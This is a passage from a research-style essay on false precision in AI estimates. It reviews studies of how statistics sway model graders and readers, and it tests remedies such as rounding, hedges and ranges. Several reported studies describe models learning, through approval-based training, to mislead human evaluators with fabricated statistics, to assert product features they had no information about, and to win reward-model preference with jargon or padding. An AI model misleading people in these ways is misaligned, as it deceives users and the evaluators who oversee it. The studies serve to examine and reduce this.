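In the customer question, the impossible interval added much less influence than a valid one. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it added no influence beyond that of the method description, which is how Pradhan and Goley say a rational reader would respond. In the other two subjects, impossible statistics added more influence than valid ones. That makes sense if the models didn't recognize the flaw, because a correlation of 0.97 looks like better evidence than the 0.71 in the valid version.

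So models mostly discounted a flaw that was visible in the numbers, but were swayed by flaws that take specialist knowledge to see. Spotting a wrong replacement rate in the battery answer would also take specialist knowledge.

### Noticing a flaw without acting on it

The models did better when they saw the analyst's claim alone and had to review its statistics. They identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five of the six models identified the impossible correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model identified the impossible p-value more than 23% of the time. The models also criticized every valid claim, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw.

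With four sources, the models rarely raised the problem. The five models with available reasoning traces questioned the interval in 12% to 29% of cases and the other flaws in about 6% or fewer. Even after questioning the interval, they endorsed the analyst roughly half to three quarters of the time. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious, then gave the analyst "significant weight" and estimated 52% to 55%. The other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst gave 49%, so the analyst's influence was between 0.8 and 0.9.

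Endorsing the analyst can be reasonable. The other sources gave no method, so an analyst with 2,400 records and a badly calculated interval might still be the best of the four. Giving the analyst extra weight because of the impossible numbers is harder to defend.

Pradhan and Goley also tried asking the models to be careful. A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically made little difference. A checklist that named the exact kinds of flaw in the experiment had larger effects, shown here on the influence index:

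| Model | Impossible statistics, without → with checklist | Valid statistics, without → with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

The three models that became less trusting of impossible statistics also became less trusting of valid ones, which Pradhan and Goley call "blanket skepticism". That seems too harsh, because the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics grew for all six models, from at most 0.10 to at least 0.11. For GPT-5.4 it reached 0.28 with hardly any loss of trust in valid figures. Still, the checklist is unrealistic, because its writer has to know what kinds of flaw to expect.

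These findings all concern models as readers, and people may respond differently. A model that grades answers also usually looks at one or two at a time instead of combining four sources, so it might catch as many flaws as the models that saw the claim alone.

### Do model graders prefer answers with numbers?

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models as graders on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. In one test, a model added specific details, such as numbers and complex terms, to the worse answer and removed such details from the better one. The researchers then counted how often a grader that had originally picked the better answer switched to the worse one. They call this preference for specific details concreteness bias, and they ran a similar test for length.

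| Grader | Type | Switched because of details | Switched because of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 1.7% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | General model | 5.6% | 30.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General model | 45.5% | 66.0% |
| Prometheus 7B | Model trained to grade | 68.6% | 51.2% |
| Auto-J 13B | Model trained to grade | 75.1% | 73.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | Reward model | 7.9% | 15.5% |
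| Llama 3.1 8B Base RM | Reward model | 38.2% | 31.8% |

Added details had almost no effect on the best general models but swayed some specialized graders most of the time. Results for the seven reward models, which matter most here because developers use them in training, ranged from 7.8% to 38.2%.

The test may understate the bias in strong models. Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice still matched the human one after the rewriting. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, but also any in which the added details had misled Gemini. The test also mixes numbers with technical terms, so it can't isolate the effect of an extra digit.

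Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that a slight human preference for technical jargon grew in training. In a sample of the training data for four reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. When the researchers added jargon to answers but changed little else, the reward models favored the new versions far more than people did, and disagreed with the majority of human raters more than half the time.

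But the same reward models also favored vague answers, which made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Graders may therefore reward anything that makes an answer seem thorough, not just precision, and a list of broad claims can do that as well as a chain of multiplications. If so, a reward model might not penalize a vague estimate like "a few thousand" as long as the working looked substantial.

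*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites a finding that model graders penalize expressions of uncertainty while people do not. If that holds for estimates, a model grader could mark down "I am guessing that 7% of residents own an e-bike" for admitting that the number is a guess. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), when developers correct for length, training is most likely to reward expressed confidence and excessive agreement with the user instead.

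Stronger graders seem harder to fool. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured bias toward meaningless padding at 0.55 for a very small model and about 0.13 for stronger ones, so training with a stronger grader could still reward some padding.

### More claims, less accuracy

Studies of political persuasion show how an answer can become more convincing and less accurate at the same time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people discussed political issues with models that tried to change their minds. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was just told to be persuasive.

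With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 62% of the claims were accurate with the instruction and 78% without it. These figures imply more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation with the instruction, compared with about two without it.

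The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 drafts. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the added claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points, so the reward model must have been selecting for other things too.

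*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the amount of text mattered in a similar way. Models were more persuasive than elite debaters, but their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the models had to write as briefly and slowly as people do.

Changing someone's view on a policy is different from convincing them that a number is right, and a checkable claim doesn't have to contain figures. The closest parallel in the battery answer is its four claims about e-bikes in a few lines.

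### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the question-answering model, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked code in a pilot study.

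Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program.

| Training | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
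| Passages, chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the training, although the models had barely improved at the tasks. The last column shows overreliance, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

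One of the model's arguments resembles a calculation from guesses. The model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with figures such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy, and Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." This is a single example, and the researchers didn't measure how much the numbers contributed to the overall effect.

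Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later found serious problems in the code. It cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When the three researchers trained a model the same way, it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

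Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the version based on chatbot preferences. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the other two versions, so we don't know whether training would still have made wrong answers more convincing.

Wen and colleagues defend their setup in a reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either.

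Given this critique, the experiment is poor evidence about ordinary training, where a model can often score well by being right. But the experiment may be more relevant to the battery question. A grader choosing between two estimates of an unknown number can judge only how good the working looks, much like the reward models, which were not given the passages.

### When the model doesn't know

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what training on approval does when a model lacks the information a user wants. A model acted as a shopping assistant, and the user asked whether a product had some feature, such as 8K resolution. The model's data sometimes confirmed the feature, sometimes ruled it out, and sometimes contained no information about it.

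When the model had no information about whether the product had the feature, it claimed the feature was there in 20.9% of cases before training on user satisfaction and 84.5% afterward. When the data ruled the feature out, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They concluded that training had made the model's statements depend less on what it believed, more than it had confused the model about what was true.

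This was an extreme case, because the training rewarded immediate satisfaction and the model was small. But it shows that training can teach a model to state as fact something it lacks the information to support. A model that writes "owners replace 18% of batteries each year" may be doing the same, although the shopping claims were about yes-or-no features rather than estimates.

The timing of the feedback also matters. A shopper eventually finds out whether the product has the feature, and might then grade the answer lower. *RLHS* (2025) shows that feedback given before people know the outcome encourages models to raise their scores without serving users better, and proposes collecting it afterward. With the battery answer, though, the user may never learn the outcome.

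### Is this why models answer "4,366"?

These studies show that the appearance of rigor can sway graders, and that training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. This may explain why models give exact totals from guesses, but that is an inference, since none of the studies compared how many digits a model used in its estimates before and after training on graders' preferences.

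Models could also have learned the habit from people. Textbooks, interview guides and business plans are full of estimates that multiply a population by a few assumed rates, often without rounding the result. A model trained on such text would write "4,366" even if no grader had preferred it. Training on math problems could have the same effect, since an automatic checker would accept 4,366 as the product of five numbers but reject "a few thousand".

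Models may also show their working because it helps. Breaking a question into parts made people's estimates of some very large quantities much more accurate, and graders may reward it partly for that reason, although the evidence that it helps models is weaker. This could explain why a model breaks the question into parts, but not why it gives the total to four digits.

Pradhan and Goley's results for OLMo 3 are some evidence that graders aren't to blame for everything. Its developers released versions from several stages of training. The first had only learned to imitate example answers, and it already gave impossible statistics almost as much influence as valid ones. The difference on the influence index was 0.02 both in that version and after preference training, so preference training neither created nor corrected the weakness in this model. That result is about how a model reads statistics,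 and the cause could be different for the ones it writes.

The same series of models could help separate the explanations. Researchers could ask each version to estimate quantities whose true values are known, then record the number of digits, the number of steps and the error ratio. If exact totals were already common in the first version, imitation would be the likely source. If they became more common after preference training while the error ratios stayed the same, that would suggest the graders were responsible. Both explanations could be true, since a model might pick up the habit from human writing and keep it because graders never discouraged it.

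## How can a model give its guesses without inviting undue trust?

The simplest way for a model to avoid false precision is to round its guesses, for example by answering the battery question with "about 4,000" instead of 4,366. Some forecasters object that rounding throws information away. Other remedies keep the number and add a warning, a range or a mark beside each doubtful step. Any of these remedies works if readers accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

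### Does rounding lose information?

The case for rounding is that readers take digits as evidence. Mark Lowenthal, who spent decades in U.S. intelligence, asked in a textbook what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction." He thought the analyst was relying on gut feeling either way.

But vague wording can mislead too. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues give the example of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success." Kennedy took that to mean the odds were good.

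The researchers measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are made vaguer, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a U.S. intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters gave probabilities for 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers sorted the forecasts into a few ranges, replaced each forecast with the middle of its range, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. With two ranges, for example, 60% and 95% both become 75%.

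This table shows the median loss of accuracy. The "superforecasters" were the top 2% of performers in each year.

| Forecasts rounded to | Untrained people working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases in 2015 U.S. intelligence guidelines | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal ranges | 0.2% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three equal ranges | 3.6% | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two equal ranges | 9.9% | 22.1% | 141.7% |

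Rounding made every group's forecasts worse, so even untrained people's probabilities contained more information than "likely" or "unlikely" can convey. But rounding to seven ranges made the untrained people's forecasts only 0.2% worse, and that difference could be chance.

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their original scores were so good. Suppose one of them gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. The Brier score is 0.02², or 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to the middle of the lowest of seven equal ranges, about 7%, raises the score to 0.005, which is about 13 times worse, though both forecasts were excellent. The 2015 guidelines worsened scores less because their ranges are narrower near 0% and 100%.

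### A precise guess with a warning about how easily it could change

In the forum post *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis draws on this research to argue that people should give their exact best guess, even a shaky one, and say separately how far they would expect it to move if they learned more. One example is a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan, with the comment that another five hours of work would probably move the figure by six points.

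Lewis uses "resilience" to mean how well a guess would hold up under further research. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and more research won't change that. Someone might also give a 50% chance that it is before noon in a town they have never heard of, but a few seconds online would move that guess close to 0% or 100%. Rounding can't show this difference, because both numbers are already round.

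Lewis also points out that rounding errors carry forward. If someone rounds 12% to 10% and then multiplies it by other guesses, the result is a sixth too low even if the other guesses are exact.

The evidence that rounding makes forecasts less accurate is weaker for small amounts of rounding. Lewis reports that rounding to the nearest 10% significantly hurt only the superforecasters, and rounding to the nearest 5% didn't significantly hurt any group. Lewis thinks the losses were real but too small to detect, since a digit can be slightly informative even when the forecaster often gets it wrong. A commenter objected that knowing an estimate is roughly 20% provides most of the value of knowing it is 23%. Lewis agreed that the first digit is worth more, but saw no reason to discard the second.

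### What would a model lose by rounding?

These results may not carry over to a model's guess that 7% of residents own an e-bike. The forecasters could look for evidence and revise their forecasts, and their questions closed within about 11 weeks on average. The superforecasters had also shown they were good at forecasting. An unsupported guess is probably more like the forecasts of untrained forecasters, who lost the least accuracy from rounding.

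The digits also have different origins. A forecaster who says 12% instead of 10% has made a judgment, however small, whereas the 66 in 4,366 came only from the multiplication.

The cost of rounding the battery answer is easy to estimate. If the errors in the four guesses are independent, the ranges used earlier give the logarithm of the answer a standard deviation of 0.732. Rounding 4,366 to 4,000 moves the logarithm by 0.088. The average squared error then becomes:

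0.732² + 0.088² = 0.544

Without rounding, it is 0.536, so rounding makes the estimate about 1.4% worse. A reader would hardly notice that loss and would no longer have reason to think "about 4,000" came from a count.

Lewis's warning about errors carrying forward still applies to the inputs. If the model rounded every guess to one digit before multiplying, it would get:

900,000 × 0.07 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 5,040

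That is 15% above the original total, so a model should keep the digits while it calculates and round only the figure it reports. If the reader wants to put the result into a spreadsheet, the model can supply the unrounded figure as well.

It would also help if the model said how much more research could change its estimate, for example that an hour with local sales data could easily double or halve it. This would be a guess too, but developers could check such guesses by giving the model an hour's worth of searches and comparing how far the estimate moved with how far the model had predicted.

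It's less clear that the statement would offset the influence of an exact number. The warning in the salary experiment didn't lead people to ask for more money, and a reader could likewise remember 4,366 and forget the sentence after it.

### Warnings, highlights and missing totals

Bo and colleagues tested three remedies in their jar experiment, the task most like the battery question. Their 400 participants first made their own guesses. One group then saw the model's ordinary calculation, and the others saw one of these versions:

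- The calculation ended with a reminder to verify the information.
- Red or pink highlighting marked words to which the model had given a low probability as it wrote them.
- The calculation stopped before the last step, so people had to work out the total themselves.

Advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's first guess. The table shows how often people moved more than halfway toward the advice.

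| Version | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calculation | 80% | 61% |
| Reminder to verify | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighted words | 80% | 58% |
| Total left out | 45% | 45% |

Leaving out the total reduced reliance on bad advice the most, but it reduced reliance on good advice even more. People followed good and bad advice equally often, so they were no longer telling the two apart. Oddly, the paper reports the smaller drop as statistically significant but not the larger one. This version also took people nearly twice as long relative to the time they spent on their own guesses.

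The reminder reduced reliance on bad advice by eight points and on good advice by six, and either change could be due to chance. It worked better on logic questions, where people followed more of the good advice (71% instead of 66%) and less of the bad (44% instead of 56%). Bo and colleagues warn that readers may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer.

Highlighting made almost no difference on this measure, perhaps because it marks uncertainty about wording rather than about facts. A model can split its probability between "about" and "roughly", where the choice doesn't matter, yet give "7%" a high probability when the true rate is 2%. People who saw the highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

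If everyone had kept whichever guess was closer to the truth, their own or the model's, the average error would have been 29%. The actual average error was 47%, about the same as before they saw any advice.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hedged wording has worked better than these remedies in at least one experiment. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which got half of the questions wrong. For two groups, the researchers chose half of the AI's answers at random and added a hedge to the start of each. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems," and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems."

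The figures for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis. False trust can be calculated from them because the AI gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

| Answers people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| First-person group, not hedged | 92.2% | 56.4% | 38.0% |
| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% | 35.0% |
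| Impersonal group, not hedged | 94.8% | 67.2% | 41.5% |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% | 38.5% |

Within the first-person group, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 points and of right answers by only 3.0. The impersonal hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers more, by 15.2 points, but it also made people reject many more right ones. People in the first-person group were more careful even when an answer had no hedge, perhaps because they had seen hedges on other answers.

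Overall, people who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, while those who saw no hedges answered 63.9% correctly. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy to 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement.

These hedges were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones, so readers couldn't use them to decide which answers to doubt. A model that could estimate when it was likely to be wrong could do better. If the model had hedged only its wrong answers and people in the first-person group had reacted the same way, they would have accepted 92.2% of right answers and 48.0% of wrong ones. No current model can identify its wrong answers that accurately, but doing so even roughly would help.

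Part of the benefit seems to come from people checking the answers themselves. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers. Participants with no AI, nearly all of whom searched, did slightly better than any other group, at 74.2%. But a determined person could find the answers to these medical questions, while a search for the number of e-bike batteries a particular city discards may turn up nothing.

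First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges. One participant complained that the AI was "very non-committal in its answers." Training models on users' approval could therefore remove the hedges.

### Does a range cost trust?

Readers may accept a numerical range more easily than a statement that the model is "not sure." In experiments with human advisers, people judged confident advisers more favorably than ones who said they were "not sure," but they did not dislike advisers for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

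If readers treat models the same way, a model could write "between 1,000 and 20,000" without seeming less competent. That removes one objection to ranges, but it doesn't show that ranges prevent undue trust. Readers might still rely on the middle of the range as much as they would have relied on a single figure.

A range that is too narrow could add to the problem, because it makes a bad estimate look as if someone had worked out its margin of error. Models' ranges are usually too narrow without a conformal correction.

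### Marking the doubtful steps

A reader couldn't tell from a single hedge at the top of the battery answer that the population is reliable and the ownership rate is not, so it seems natural to mark each step separately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, who answered eight medical questions using responses from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong.

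One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole response. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own uncertainty score. The last group saw the response with its uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could open links or search the web.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
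| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| The whole response | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often overall, but the researchers found no sign that any display changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

Scores for each step also led people to check less, which matters for the battery answer. People who saw the scores searched the web for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no scores, and they opened fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram made people feel able to judge the answer without outside help. But they were no more accurate, and were less confident in their own answers.

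In the group with scores for each step, people searched on 33.9% of the questions the model got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. The group without scores showed no significant difference. So the scores may have led people to search less often but choose better when to search.

The quality of the scores was a serious limitation. The researchers didn't select responses with accurate scores, because they wanted to reproduce how models behave, and models are often confident in wrong answers. Scores that reliably pointed to the mistakes might have worked better. The diagram also rearranged the response and added counterarguments, so the scores alone may not explain the change in people's behavior.

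### Can readers learn to check an estimate?

If the model can't identify which of its guesses are wrong, readers might learn to identify them themselves. The lessons that Lichtenstein and colleagues gave are the closest test of this, and they led to only about one extra correct decision per 25 questions.

Lichtenstein and colleagues found a bias from wrong facts, and readers of the battery answer are especially exposed to it. Someone who has just read that 7% of residents own an e-bike may use that figure in their own calculation, get a similar total, and think they have confirmed the answer.

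A better check would use none of the model's inputs. Suppose the city's recycling center reports that it received 12 tonnes of e-bike batteries last year, and a typical battery weighs about 3 kilograms. That gives about 4,000 batteries without using an ownership rate or a replacement rate. Agreement between the two estimates would then be some evidence that the model's is about right, because a mistake about ownership couldn't have affected both.

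### Rewriting the battery answer

The evidence favors a reply that admits in the first person that it is a guess, gives a rounded total and shows where the doubt lies. To name the input that matters most, the model needs a range for each one. Suppose it is least sure about ownership and thinks the true rate could be three times higher or lower than 7%. The other ranges stay as they were, at a factor of 2 for the replacement rate and the waste share and 1.1 for the batteries per bike. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

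√(1.099² + 0.693² + 0.693² + 0.095²) = 1.475

That is a factor of about 4.4 either way, which gives a 90% range of roughly 1,000 to 19,000. Ownership accounts for 55% of the variance. Looking it up would narrow the factor to 2.7. The model could then write:

> I'm not sure, but I'd guess about 4,000 a year. The true figure could easily be as low as 1,000 or as high as 20,000.
>
> - **Population:** 900,000 (known, from your question)
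> - **Residents who own an e-bike:** 7% (guess, perhaps 2% to 20%)
> - **Batteries per e-bike:** 1.1 (guess, perhaps 1.0 to 1.2)
> - **Batteries replaced each year:** 18% (guess, perhaps 9% to 36%)
> - **Replaced batteries that enter the city's waste:** 35% (guess, perhaps 18% to 70%)
>
> A local survey of e-bike ownership would improve this estimate most. If the ownership rate is really 3%, the total falls to about 2,000. I have left out batteries inside scrapped bikes, which would raise the total.

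The reply doesn't label its range a 90% range, because the model hasn't been shown to give ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. If its ranges for the inputs were as overconfident as GPT-5.4's forecasts, a true 90% range for the total would be about 500 to 36,000.

Researchers have tested some of these changes separately, mostly on other kinds of question:

| Change | Closest evidence | Result |
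|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but" | Medical questions, Kim and colleagues | Fewer wrong answers accepted, and slightly fewer right ones |
| Rounded total | Advice with more or fewer digits, Schultze and Loschelder | People used rounder advice less, but the result doesn't separate good advice from bad |
| Range for the total | Human advisers | No dislike of advisers who gave ranges |
| Doubt shown for each input | Medical questions, Villavicencio and colleagues | No fewer wrong answers accepted, and fewer searches |
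| "Known" and "guess" labels | None of these experiments | Unknown |
| Naming the input to look up | None of these experiments | Unknown |

The last two changes seem the most useful for a calculation, because they point readers to something they can check. They could also backfire, because a model that labels its guesses so carefully may look unusually honest, and readers might then trust the total more. The list of ranges also makes the reply longer, and people tend to be more confident in longer explanations. Mentioning the scrapped bikes is similar to giving arguments against an answer, which seemed to help readers reject wrong answers, though the benefit in that experiment too could have been due to chance.

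The rewritten answer lets people make a different decision, whether or not it changes how much they trust the model. Suppose the city is about to build a recycling line that can handle 5,000 batteries a year. The original answer of 4,366 suggests that this is enough, with room to spare. The ranges in the rewritten answer imply about a 44% chance that the line would be too small, even before counting the batteries in scrapped bikes. To be 90% sure that the line is big enough, the city would need one that can handle about 14,000 batteries a year, or it could pay for the ownership survey first.
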